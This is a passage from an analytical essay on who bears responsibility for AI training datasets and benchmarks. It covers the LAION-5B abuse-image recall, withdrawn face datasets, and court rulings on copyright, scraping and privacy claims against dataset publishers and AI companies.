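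Both decisions seem reasonable given the content. WMDP could leave out the most hazardous material and still be a useful test, whereas the VCT is designed to test practical troubleshooting. The weakness of the VCT's arrangement is that the companies whose models it tests hold the questions. It would be better to add a set of questions that no developer sees, run by an evaluator that publishes results for every major model. WMDP's 122 secret questions show how much even a small private set can add.

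### Benchmark authors and product certifiers

Courts have dealt with a similar problem in products that carry another company's seal of approval. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), a California woman sued after she fell on her vinyl kitchen floor in shoes she had bought that day, which she said were dangerously slippery. The shoes carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine, whose owner, Hearst, charged for its use. She alleged that Hearst had either never tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

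The appeal court held that a company that endorses a product for its own profit must take ordinary care, even toward buyers it has no contract with. It rejected strict liability because Hearst had neither made nor supplied the shoes. Hearst had promised only a replacement or refund under its seal, but the court held that this did not limit what Hearst might owe for an injury. The ruling let the case go ahead without deciding whether Hearst had been careless. Its reach is limited, since another California court, in *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), rejected a claim against a magazine over a product it had advertised, and distinguished the case from one involving a seal.

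The European case arose from a scandal over breast implants that a French manufacturer had filled with industrial silicone. Elisabeth Schmitt had hers removed and, because the manufacturer was by then insolvent, sued TÜV Rheinland, the German body it had appointed to audit its quality system, for €40,000. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that such a body has no general duty to make surprise inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records, but must act when evidence suggests that a device breaks the rules. The court agreed that the body's role was meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

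Benchmark authors resemble these certifiers in some ways. They offer independent expertise, they can foresee that buyers will rely on the results, and they may still be solvent when the company that sold the product is not. The court in *Hanberry* relied on a rule that makes a person who carelessly gives false information liable for physical harm to third parties they should have expected to be at risk. Under that rule, benchmark authors might even be liable to a patient who had never heard of the benchmark but was injured because a doctor relied on it.

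The comparison fails for most academic benchmarks, though. Hearst vouched for particular shoes, took money for it and controlled who used its seal. A university that publishes test questions does not vouch for any model, and usually earns nothing when a developer quotes a score. It supplies a test and leaves developers to interpret the results. The score may also be accurate, in which case the misleading statement is the developer's conclusion that its model is safe.

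The comparison is much closer for an evaluator that takes a developer's money, tests a specific model and lets the developer advertise the result. That evaluator lends its reputation to a product, so a duty of ordinary care seems fair. Imposing the same duty on everyone who posts benchmarks would mainly discourage academics from writing them. The European court's requirement to act on evidence is a better model for academics, at least as a professional norm. Academics who learn that developers are training on their questions, or citing their benchmark for something it doesn't measure, should say so on the benchmark's download page.

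## What happens when a released dataset has to be withdrawn

A warning on a download page only reaches people who visit the page again, and most users of an old dataset already have their copy. This matters most when a fault is serious enough that the publisher has to withdraw the dataset. Publishers of research datasets rarely have records of who holds a copy, whereas carmakers can recall a faulty model because registration records show who owns one.

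### How an investigator found abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-documented recall is of LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image links used in training Stable Diffusion. LAION had known for years that its datasets might include links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In 2021 its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote in the group's public chat that the team had tried to remove such links but "there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023). In August 2022 someone alerted Hugging Face to an entry whose caption suggested paedophilia. Seven months later, one of LAION-5B's engineers replied that the link was dead and they had removed the entry anyway.

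After seeing another suspicious caption, the AI researcher Alex Champandard alerted David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied online abuse. Thiel started work around September 2023. American law generally bars researchers from viewing such images, even to confirm what they are, so he had to find them without viewing them.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several automated methods to find child sexual abuse images in LAION's dataset. Thiel began with links that LAION's own classifier had scored as likely to be unsafe. Microsoft's PhotoDNA tool computed a fingerprint, or hash, of each picture and compared it with those of known abuse images. These fingerprints change little when someone resizes a picture, so the tool can recognise altered copies. The Canadian Centre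 for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view the material, checked the matches. Thiel also used the dataset's numerical descriptions of images to look for pictures similar to the confirmed ones.

According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the team examined more than 32 million entries and found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM. Outside experts confirmed 1,008 of these, or about one in every 5.8 million links in the full dataset. Thiel thought this was a significant undercount, because lists of known images are incomplete and many of the linked pictures had gone offline. Some images appeared repeatedly, which makes a model more likely to reproduce those victims' likenesses.

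### Who heard about it first

Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the team reported the links to the Canadian centre and its American counterpart, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The team did not tell LAION. LAION's *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (2024) complains that LAION heard about the study from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. People who find security flaws in software usually warn the maintainer privately first, and LAION argues that Stanford should have done the same.

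The complaint is fair, since a private warning in the autumn would probably have prevented some downloads, each of which created another copy that LAION could not retrieve. But it would have done nothing about the copies people already had. Reporting to the child-protection centres was also more urgent, because they can get the images themselves taken offline, which helps victims whatever happens to the dataset. The seven-month wait for an answer to the 2022 report doesn't suggest that LAION and Hugging Face had a good system for handling private warnings.

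### Removing the links

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and the older LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day it heard about the suspect links. It had no list of the people who held copies, so it posted a request on its website asking them to delete their copies or remove the links themselves.

Repairing the dataset took eight months. LAION had computed fingerprints of the images in early 2023 for an unrelated security study, so it could compare them with lists from child-protection groups without opening any images. The Canadian centre supplied 14 million fingerprints and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation 2.2 million. Together with further fingerprints from Thiel, these matched 2,236 links, including all 1,008 that outside experts had confirmed for the Stanford study. LAION removed them and released Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links, on 30 August 2024.

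LAION calls its count of 2,236 links a "strict upper bound", reasoning that many of them were already dead. The bound holds only for images that the child-protection groups already knew about. LAION's fingerprints also match only identical files, unlike PhotoDNA's, so they would miss a resized copy of a known image. Of the 3,114 fingerprints Thiel supplied, only 1,714 matched anything in LAION's records. LAION partly compensated with a broader filter that removed entries with both a very high unsafe score and suspicious words in the caption.

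The filter also hid which links were suspect. If LAION had removed only those 2,236 links, anyone with the old version could have compared it with the new one and obtained a directory of abuse images. Instead, the filter removed about 65 million entries, or roughly 29,000 for every suspect link. People who need to keep an old copy can now clean it by deleting everything that is missing from the new one. The same method works for datasets built from LAION-5B, which makes it the most useful part of the recall.

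Fingerprint lists do not help find pictures that are legal but private. Human Rights Watch (2024) found photographs of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset. LAION removed the 399 links that Human Rights Watch sent, but said that many of them led to nothing sensitive. Other families would have to find their pictures among billions before they could ask for their removal.

### The models trained on the old version

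LAION could correct its list but had no control over the models others had trained on it. Stability AI told 404 Media that it had trained its own models on a filtered part of LAION-5B, and that Runway, not Stability AI, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5. Google said it had used LAION-400M only for the first research version of its Imagen generator, which it never released. Imagen's developers had audited that dataset, found pornography and racist slurs in it, and judged it unfit for public use. Google could act on that finding because nobody outside the company had the model.

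Thiel praised LAION's repairs but said the next step was to withdraw the tainted models, according to ABC News. Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face the same month, though exact copies stayed online.

Retraining a model on the cleaned list would not necessarily make it safe. Thiel concluded that the abuse images probably had some influence on the models, but that a model can also combine what it learns from adult pornography with what it learns from ordinary pictures of children. The standard version of Re-LAION-5B still links to a good deal of pornography. A second version leaves out about 176 million entries to remove most of it, and is the better choice for training an image generator.

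American regulators can sometimes order a company to destroy a model, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. By late 2023 the Federal Trade Commission had used it in five cases involving improperly obtained data. It suits a model that exists only on a company's own computers, but an order against Runway would not have applied to people who had already downloaded Stable Diffusion.

A host that wants to remove only the dangerous models first has to identify them, but the obvious test would produce illegal images. In July 2026 researchers announced an auditing method that checks whether a model can make such images, without having it generate any pictures, according to WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. This could let a site like Hugging Face check models before distributing them.

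### Face datasets that stayed in use

LAION at least explained what was wrong and offered a replacement. The publishers of three large face datasets did much less when they withdrew them in 2019 and 2020. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M held about 10 million pictures of nearly 100,000 people, taken from the web without their consent. DukeMTMC was video of people on Duke University's campus. MegaFace, from the University of Washington, contained 4.75 million faces from photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr. The artist Adam Harvey and the Financial Times had drawn attention to the datasets' use in surveillance research.

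Microsoft told reporters that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". It also said that a former employee had run the site, according to Biometric Update. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's rules on research with human subjects, but not through any official channel for the dataset. Microsoft's page ended up containing only filler text and Duke's web address stopped working, so neither site had a notice asking visitors to stop using the data.

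Many researchers kept using the two datasets after they were withdrawn. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed 946 papers that cited these datasets, a third called Labeled Faces in the Wild, or versions derived from them. In a sample of one paper in five, it found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals. If the sample is typical, the totals were around 270 and 365. Some of those papers probably reported work begun before the withdrawals. However, the analysis also missed derivatives the researchers did not know about and all unpublished use by companies and police forces, so actual use could well be higher.

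Most of the continued use was through derivatives. The team found no surviving copy of the original DukeMTMC, but DukeMTMC-ReID, which contains cropped pictures for recognising the same person on different cameras, remained available. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan had earlier counted 135 papers that used Duke's data after its removal, at least 116 of them through derived datasets (*Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*). MS-Celeb-1M was easier to get. The original was still on two public archives, five derived datasets contained its images, and 20 code repositories offered models trained on it.

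Researchers also have a legitimate reason to keep using an old dataset, since their results have to be comparable with everyone else's. The surveillance company SenseTime gave this reason for using MegaFace. The need for comparable results makes a quiet withdrawal especially ineffective, because no researcher wants to be the first to give up the standard test.

Microsoft's takedown of MS-Celeb-1M weakened the dataset's licence, which allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution. Microsoft had published the licence on the website it emptied, so anyone who found a copy of the dataset elsewhere could no longer read the official terms. Peng and colleagues found that only three of 21 repositories with models trained on the dataset kept the non-commercial restriction.

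MegaFace is the most frustrating of the three, because the university had a list of the people who asked for it. Applicants had to give their names and agree to non-commercial use, but a New York Times request in 2019 was approved within a minute, according to the newspaper's article *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology* (reproduced by IGPA, a University of Illinois institute). A Times reporter later obtained the list through a public-records request. Harvey (2021) reports in *MegaFace* that the list included Europol, the Turkish police, the camera maker Hikvision and the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

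The university could have used the list to write to every applicant when it stopped distributing MegaFace in June 2020. It said publicly that the challenge had ended and the platform was too much work to maintain, which gave people with copies no reason to delete them. By then other groups had built at least three more datasets from MegaFace.

### Open datasets and hidden ones

The best defence of LAION is that its openness made Thiel's study possible. He worked from links, safety scores and numerical descriptions that LAION had chosen to publish, and Champandard could read the captions without anyone's permission. LAION argues that openness lets the research community keep checking and improving a dataset. Most large AI companies do not publish their training data, and many of them collect it from the same web. The discovery of abuse images in LAION-5B is therefore poor evidence that it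 was worse than other datasets. Fortune (2023) also pointed out that Thiel did not scan other public datasets for the study.

A hidden dataset is much harder to check than a released one. Plaintiffs suing xAI allege that the company trained its Grok chatbot on child abuse images and that Grok recreated victims' abuse, according to Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026). The allegations may be false, but independent researchers cannot download Grok's training data and run PhotoDNA on it, so the plaintiffs will probably need a court to make xAI hand over its records.

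However, the open release that let Thiel find the images also made LAION-5B impossible to recall. At least sixteen months passed between the first complaint to Hugging Face and the withdrawal, and people could download the dataset throughout. A company that finds abuse images in a private dataset can quickly delete every copy, though outsiders cannot verify this. Atkinson calls it circular to argue that more open releases will cure the harms of open releases, and in this case he has a point, because LAION learned what to fix from an inspection after publication, when it was too late to fix most of the copies.

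Checking before publication would have avoided much of this. Thiel told 404 Media that LAION could have used a method like his before release. LAION now recommends that anyone collecting images from the web first get fingerprint lists from child-protection groups. LAION did not fully follow this advice with its 2026 video dataset, which it collected without safety filters.

Openness is therefore a stronger argument for letting outsiders inspect training data than for letting everybody keep a copy. A publisher could let people run tests on a dataset without downloading it, as in the sandbox the senators suggested for LLaMA, and companies could offer the same access to their own datasets. An independent body should perhaps decide who gets access, since a company choosing its own inspectors might not have chosen Champandard, an outsider following a hunch.

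### What a working recall would need

To withdraw a dataset, a publisher needs to know who has it, which version they have, and how to reach them, and somebody has to be paid to do the work. Few existing releases meet more than one or two of these conditions.

| Dataset | Record of recipients | Who looks after it | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| DukeMTMC | None | Its creators, until they took it down | An apology, but no official notice |
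| MegaFace | Names of applicants | The university, until 2020 | Said the challenge had ended |
| LAION-5B | None | LAION | Public request to delete or clean copies |
| Re-LAION-5B | Affiliations of applicants | LAION | Instructions for cleaning old copies |
| LAION-BVD | Applicants for the full videos only | LAION and its partners | No recall so far |

A register is inexpensive but can compromise recipients' privacy, since a public university may have to disclose their names, as happened with MegaFace. It also records only people who get the dataset directly from its publisher. Peng and colleagues suggest that publishers set terms for derived datasets and require permission for any kind they have not approved in advance. If publishers also asked for a contact address with each new derivative, they could pass warnings down the chain.

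Without version numbers, people can't tell whether their copy of a dataset includes a correction. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) gives the example of Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements used by generations of students. It had been in use for years before researchers discovered that several versions with different measurements were in circulation. None of the 38 datasets whose management Peng and colleagues examined had a permanent identifier, and only six of 60 papers gave a web address or similar information for finding the data. A conference that wanted to reject papers using withdrawn data would struggle to identify them.

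The withdrawal notice should stay where the download used to be and tell people to stop using the data. The website Papers with Code did this for Tiny Images, a dataset withdrawn over offensive labels and lack of consent. But a notice in one place doesn't reach copies elsewhere, as scientific publishing shows. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific texts for training language models, and estimated that about a third were there. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Yet OpenAlex, a public index of research, had flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers that the same project looked up, so whoever builds such a collection could check for retractions automatically. Hugging Face could similarly show a warning on every model that lists a withdrawn dataset.

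A recall should not destroy every copy, because scholars may need to study the data behind systems that are still in use. A restricted archive would allow this for lawful material, but only organisations with legal authority to hold abuse images should keep them.

The hardest condition to meet is having a steward with money. Microsoft's employee had left, MegaFace's researchers had "moved on to other projects", and LAION describes itself as a nonprofit with limited resources. The video dataset depends on grants and, as Hochlehnert and colleagues acknowledge, on storage donated by Hugging Face. Grants end long before people stop using the data. Dataset creators told Peng and colleagues that universities already undervalue their work and that having to maintain old datasets might discourage them further. Funders could set aside part of each grant for maintenance and name an institution, rather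 than a doctoral student, to take over when the project ends. Companies that train on the data should also contribute, since they often gain the most from it and can better afford a few years of upkeep.

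## How courts have divided responsibility

People who find their work or faces in a research dataset can sue without waiting for its publisher to recall it. Some have sued either the research body that published the data or a company that used it. Courts in Germany, England and the United States have ruled on enough of these cases to give a fair idea of who is held responsible, at least for copyright and privacy claims.

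### Kneschke v LAION

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION because it had copied one of his pictures while building LAION-5B. LAION published only a link to the picture, but it had first downloaded the file to check whether the caption matched. The file came from a stock photo agency's website, whose terms forbade using automated programs to scrape or download anything "for any purpose". Kneschke asked the Hamburg courts to order LAION to stop.

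Copying a photograph without permission normally infringes copyright, but LAION relied on two exceptions for text and data mining (copying works so that software can analyse them). Both exceptions come from the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, and Germany wrote them into its Copyright Act.

| | Research exception | General exception |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Article 3 | Article 4 |
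| German act | Section 60d | Section 44b |
| Who may copy | Research organisations and some similar bodies | Anyone, including companies |
| Can the owner opt out? | No | Yes, in machine-readable form if the work is online |
| How long may the copies be kept? | As long as the research, or checking it, requires | As long as the mining requires |

Under section 60d, a research organisation must either have no commercial purpose, reinvest all its profits in research, or serve a public interest under a state-approved mandate. It loses the exception if it works with a company that has both decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results, evidently because lawmakers foresaw that a company might set up a research body to do its copying.

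The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception, and the Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 (case 5 U 104/24). According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, both courts read "scientific research" broadly. Making a dataset was enough because people could later use it to learn something, and LAION did not need a research question of its own. Commercial use by others made no difference. According to *AI and Copyright* (2025), a note from the German law firm Grünecker, the appeal court reasoned that the companies that might train on the dataset had no decisive influence over LAION.

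A company can easily pass that test. If it wants everything a nonprofit produces, it loses very little by letting everyone else have it too. Its access is then not preferential, however much money it gave the nonprofit.

The appeal court also accepted LAION's second defence, the general exception, which the lower court had left open. A valid opt-out would have defeated this defence, but the agency's ban on scraping did not qualify because it was in ordinary English and Kneschke had not shown that machines could interpret it in the second half of 2021. The lower court had been inclined to accept an opt-out in ordinary language. Current language models can easily read such a clause, so the same words might protect a picture copied today.

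Neither court decided whether anyone may train a generative model on the pictures. The appeal court ruled only on the comparison of each picture with its caption, which happened before any training. A company that obtains the dataset also doesn't get the research exception with it. If the agency added a valid machine-readable opt-out, LAION could still copy the pictures for research and publish the links, but a company that followed the links would make its own copies, and the opt-out would apply to those. The company would still gain LAION's list of which pictures match their captions, which it could not have made from the same pictures under the general exception.

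The ruling shields the body that made the dataset and leaves the companies that trained on it to defend themselves. This division is fairly sensible in law, but it leaves Kneschke with a practical gap because he would have to discover which companies used his picture and where. Developers can lose such cases in Germany. Grünecker contrasts the Hamburg ruling with *GEMA v OpenAI*, in which the Munich Regional Court found that training on copyrighted works and reproducing them in a model's answers can infringe copyright. The Hamburg appeal court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so its broad reading of "research" may not be final.

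### Getty Images v Stability AI

Kneschke had not sued Stability AI, but Getty Images, which licenses photographs to newspapers and advertisers, did so in London in January 2023. Getty alleged that Stability AI had copied millions of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion. Stability AI accepts that the training used at least some pictures from Getty's websites. But Getty had no evidence that anyone had trained the model in the United Kingdom, and it dropped the training claim shortly before closing arguments. It has since pursued a claim over the copying in a separate case in California.

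The High Court ruled on the remaining claims in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* on 4 November 2025 (Smith, 2025). The parties disputed who had released versions 1.1 to 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, which appeared on the CompVis laboratory's GitHub and Hugging Face pages. Getty relied heavily on Stability AI's messages. In June 2022 its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, asked a potential backer to support "our cutting edge open image model", and he told Amazon that the CompVis team was "part of team stability now". Stability AI had also supplied the computers and announced the launch on its website.

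The judge held that Stability AI was not directly liable for the CompVis release. She read "our" and "we" as the way collaborators talk. The licence named Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser and unnamed contributors as the copyright owners, and CompVis controlled the pages that held the files. Stability AI had only told people where to find the model by linking to those pages. Paying for the computers did not make it the publisher either. In English law, even commissioning someone else's infringement does not create direct liability.

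Someone who helps with an infringement can be jointly liable, but Getty had expressly disclaimed that argument before the trial. The judgment therefore leaves open whether a company that funds and promotes a laboratory's release shares responsibility for it. CompVis was not a defendant, so no one in the case was held responsible for the copies that people downloaded from its pages. Getty had also dropped version 1.5, which Runway released, from its claim.

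Two weeks before the public release, Apolinário Passos, apparently an engineer at Hugging Face, sent a message suggesting that the academic model have a different name from Stability AI's service, in case someone used the open model to generate "horrible things" and people blamed the service. He thought the separation would be "mutually beneficial". This is the strongest evidence of a plan to use the laboratory as a shield, but it is weak. Passos was thinking about public relations, and CompVis released the model as Stable Diffusion anyway.

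Some of the London evidence also bears on the Hamburg case. Richard Vencu, who designed LAION's data-gathering system, had worked for Stability AI since February 2022, a month before LAION announced LAION-5B. A German court might well ask whether his job and the company's donated computing gave Stability AI influence over LAION. But LAION appears to have copied Kneschke's picture in 2021, before Vencu took that job, and it gave the finished dataset to everybody.

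Stability AI was responsible for the versions it offered itself. It accepted that it had made version 1.4 available on DreamStudio, its commercial website, and had offered the version 1 models to software developers through an online service. It was not responsible for version 1.4 when people downloaded it from CompVis, although the model was the same. Most people probably used the model through DreamStudio, where the company was responsible for it. By October 2022 DreamStudio had more than 1.5 million users, according to Mostaque, while people had downloaded the open version about 200,000 times.

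Stability AI's liability on that route was narrow. Stable Diffusion sometimes put a distorted watermark from Getty, or from Getty's iStock, on the pictures it generated, because it had been trained on watermarked pictures. Stability AI argued that whoever typed the prompt was responsible, and that watermarks appeared only when users deliberately tried to produce them. The judge held the provider responsible because it could control the training pictures, while users could not and few of them wanted a watermark. Both sides' experts agreed that even the best filter would miss some watermarked pictures, but the provider still chose which filter to use. The judge found trade mark infringement in a handful of examples from versions 1 and 2, and called her findings historic and extremely limited.

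A trade mark ruling does not bind a court hearing an injury claim, but the point about control applies well there too. The doctor using the medical app cannot inspect or change the model's training data, so a company that hosts the model would find it hard to blame the doctor's prompt for the missing allergy.

Getty lost its remaining copyright claim, that bringing the model into the country amounted to importing an infringing copy. The judge held that Stable Diffusion is not such a copy because it does not store the pictures. In December 2025 she allowed Getty to appeal on this point. A win would help Getty with the later versions, which Stability AI itself released for download, but not with the CompVis release, because Getty accepted that this part of its claim would fail if Stability AI was not responsible for that release.

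### Ted Entertainment v Snap

YouTube creators in the United States have sued companies that used research datasets. In January 2026, Ted Entertainment, which runs the h3h3 channels, and two golf channels sued Snap. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that Snap used Microsoft's HD-VILA-100M list to download their videos and build a commercial video generator. The h3h3 Productions channel has 146 videos in Microsoft's list and 155 in Panda-70M, the version that Snap's researchers helped to make. The plaintiffs also accuse Snap of treating datasets as raw material for commercial training even when their licences allowed only academic or non-commercial use.

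This accusation is close to the usual definition of data laundering, but the creators' legal claim doesn't depend on it. The creators are not parties to Microsoft's terms and cannot enforce them. They also did not sue for copyright infringement. American owners generally have to register a work before they can sue over it, and most YouTube videos are unregistered.

They relied instead on section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting around technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs Inc* (2026), a law firm's note on a similar music case, explains that the statute bans trafficking in tools that defeat either access controls or copy controls, but bans using them only against access controls. The creators therefore had to argue that YouTube controls access to videos that anyone can watch for free.

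Their answer is that YouTube lets the public watch a stream but withholds the underlying file. They point to five protections:

- a "rolling cipher", a process that a viewer's player must complete before YouTube delivers the video
- limits on how much one internet address can request, with blocks on addresses that exceed them
- video addresses that work only briefly and for one session
- CAPTCHA tests, which ask visitors to prove that they are human
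- cryptographic tokens showing that a request comes from an approved player

An ordinary viewer passes these checks by using YouTube's player. Snap allegedly avoided them with a downloading program and virtual machines that kept changing their internet addresses.

Judge André Birotte refused to dismiss the creators' case against Snap on 19 August 2026, as MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reported. According to Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2026), a brief in the same creators' case against OpenAI, he found it plausible that each of the five protections controls access. In the same week, a Massachusetts court accepted the argument about the rolling cipher in two cases against the music-generator company Suno. Snap can still win, because Birotte decided only that the creators have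 a valid claim if their allegations are true. He did not have to decide whether a research-only licence makes any difference.

Other judges have since let parallel cases go ahead. Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled against ByteDance at the start of October, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026). She found it plausible that the creators had suffered harm and that ByteDance had got around at least some of the protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. Richard Seeborg let a case against Apple proceed on 9 October, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026), and a New York judge did the same in a case against Runway AI, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. A hearing on OpenAI's attempt to end the case against it is due on 17 December.

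ByteDance (2026) reasonably argued that a machine that downloads a video does not take away a viewer or an advertisement, so the creators' loss is hard to see, and that any loss came from the later copying and training, which section 1201(a) does not cover. It also pointed out that YouTube owns the protections and the creators have no control over them. ByteDance's most important complaint is that it cannot raise fair use, the defence that permits some unlicensed copying and that AI companies usually rely on. If the creators' theory holds, training could be lawful under copyright law and still be very expensive because of how the company got the files.

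Damages could be very large, because the statute lets a court award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proof of actual loss. If a court counted one act for each of the 3.3 million videos on Microsoft's list, the minimum would be about $660 million. Nobody knows yet how courts will count acts, or how many creators could share in an award.

These rulings partly close a gap by giving people with unregistered videos a claim against a company that can pay. The claim depends on YouTube's technology, not on whether the use was commercial. Somebody who posted the same video on an unprotected website would have no such claim, while a university laboratory that downloaded everything on Microsoft's list would be doing much the same thing as Snap. Under the statute, nonprofit educational institutions avoid damages if they prove that they had no reason to know they were breaking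 the law, but this will be harder to prove after this summer's rulings. LAION's newest video dataset could raise the same issue in an American court, because the team used a residential proxy network to reach the video sites.

Unfortunately, the cases could reasonably lead companies' lawyers to conclude that researchers should publish less about their data. Snap's researchers published a paper about Panda-70M, and the creators could look themselves up in the dataset. Amazon disclosed less, and it is fighting a similar suit by arguing that the creators cannot connect the company to particular datasets, according to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*. That argument can work. In *Tanzer v. Adobe*, an August case that ByteDance cites, Corley dismissed a copyright claim because the plaintiffs had not given enough facts to suggest that their works were in Adobe's training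 data.

### Vance v Microsoft and Vance v Amazon

An earlier pair of cases involved Diversity in Faces, a research dataset that IBM released in 2019. It contained about a million photographs from Flickr, with measurements of the people's facial features. IBM meant it to help researchers make facial recognition more accurate for people of all kinds, and gave it to people who applied. Microsoft and Amazon each obtained a copy.

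Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, two Illinois residents whose pictures were in the dataset, sued both companies in 2020 in Washington State, where both are headquartered. They sued under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get written consent before collecting measurements of a person's face and sets damages of $1,000 for each careless violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. The photographs' Creative Commons licences were not a defence to this claim, because a copyright licence is not consent under a privacy statute.

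Judge James Robart let the main claim proceed in 2021, rejecting the argument that the act did not cover measurements taken from photographs. But in October 2022 he ruled for Microsoft and Amazon, because the act applies only to conduct that takes place mainly in Illinois, and the people who had downloaded and looked at the dataset for the companies were in other states. The evidence also suggested that they had found the dataset unsuitable and had not used it.

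The outcome did Vance and Janecyk little injustice, since nobody showed that either company had done anything with their faces. But the same reasoning could defeat a more serious case. Even if someone's home state passes a strict privacy law, a company can avoid it by handling the data somewhere else, and a dataset that anyone can download lets the company choose where. Getty's claim about training failed in London for a similar reason.

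IBM's research-only terms did not help Vance and Janecyk or the companies. The two men had also sued IBM in Illinois, where a judge let most of their claims go forward in September 2020. A research label therefore did not automatically protect the publisher, at least from a privacy claim.

### Bartz v Anthropic

The largest payment so far came from a case that Andrea Bartz and two other authors brought against Anthropic in California in 2024. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, first from Books3 and then, in much larger numbers, from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Later it also bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

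In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled separately on Anthropic's training of a language model and on how it had obtained the books. He held that the training was fair use because the model learned from the books to produce something different, and that scanning the purchased books was also fair use. Downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not fair use, and training on some of them or buying a copy later did not change that.

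This split left Anthropic exposed to large damages. American copyright law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each registered work, and the class Alsup certified covered about 482,000 books, so the possible total ranged from roughly $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book before legal fees, and to destroy the pirated files. The court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

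Because the parties settled, no appeal court has reviewed the ruling on training. Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, ruled for Meta two days later but thought training would often be unlawful where it damaged the market for the authors' books. Alsup's ruling is therefore best read as one respected judge's view.

The treatment of Books3 is the most useful part of the case for research releases. The court gave Anthropic no credit for taking those books from a collection that researchers had assembled and used. The books were pirated copies when Shawn Presser posted them and remained so when Anthropic downloaded them. Passing data through a research body is therefore unlikely to legitimize it, at least when the research body had no right to the material either.

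However, authors received nothing for the inclusion of their books in Books3. Alsup allowed a class action over the two pirate libraries but not over Books3, chiefly because its files were harder to match to particular books and owners. An author with a book in Books3 was paid only if the same book was also in one of the libraries and met the other conditions, such as timely registration. The volunteers who compiled Books3 had no reason to keep the kind of records a court would need, and their poor records protected the company.

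The acquisition theory also does not cover companies that only build on a trained model. Anthropic was liable because it had downloaded the books itself. A startup that builds on a free EleutherAI model trained on The Pile has not downloaded any books. It gets much of the benefit of Books3 but owes the books' authors nothing under *Bartz*, unless a court decides that the model's weights contain copies of the books.

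### Who was sued and who paid

| Case | Research body involved | Was it a defendant? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneschke v LAION | LAION | Yes | LAION won |
| Getty v Stability AI | CompVis, LAION | No | Stability AI liable for a few watermarks |
| Ted Entertainment v Snap | Microsoft Research Asia, two universities | No | Snap must face the claim |
| Vance v Microsoft, Vance v Amazon | IBM | Only in a separate case | Both companies won |
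| Bartz v Anthropic | EleutherAI | No | Anthropic paid $1.5 billion |

Only Anthropic paid a large sum, and it paid for what it took directly from pirate libraries. The London trial decided liability, not damages. No court in these cases ordered a research body to pay anything, or ordered a company to pay for ignoring a research-only restriction.

Money probably explains the choice of defendants better than the law does. Plaintiffs can win little from a group of researchers with few assets, and suing one looks bad. In 2023 a group of authors that included Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, sued EleutherAI's nonprofit institute, Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg over Books3. They soon dropped the institute from the case and continued against the companies, although no court had decided that EleutherAI was entitled to publish the books.

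This may not last for publishers. Authors suing Nvidia allege that it gave its customers scripts for downloading The Pile. If so, Nvidia was in a position similar to a dataset publisher's. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) explains that the court let the authors argue that Nvidia had contributed to its customers' infringement, because the scripts allegedly had no purpose except to speed up that infringement. LAION also supplied a free tool for downloading its pictures, but that tool works on any list of image links and has many lawful uses, so it would be much easier to defend than a script written to fetch one pirated collection.

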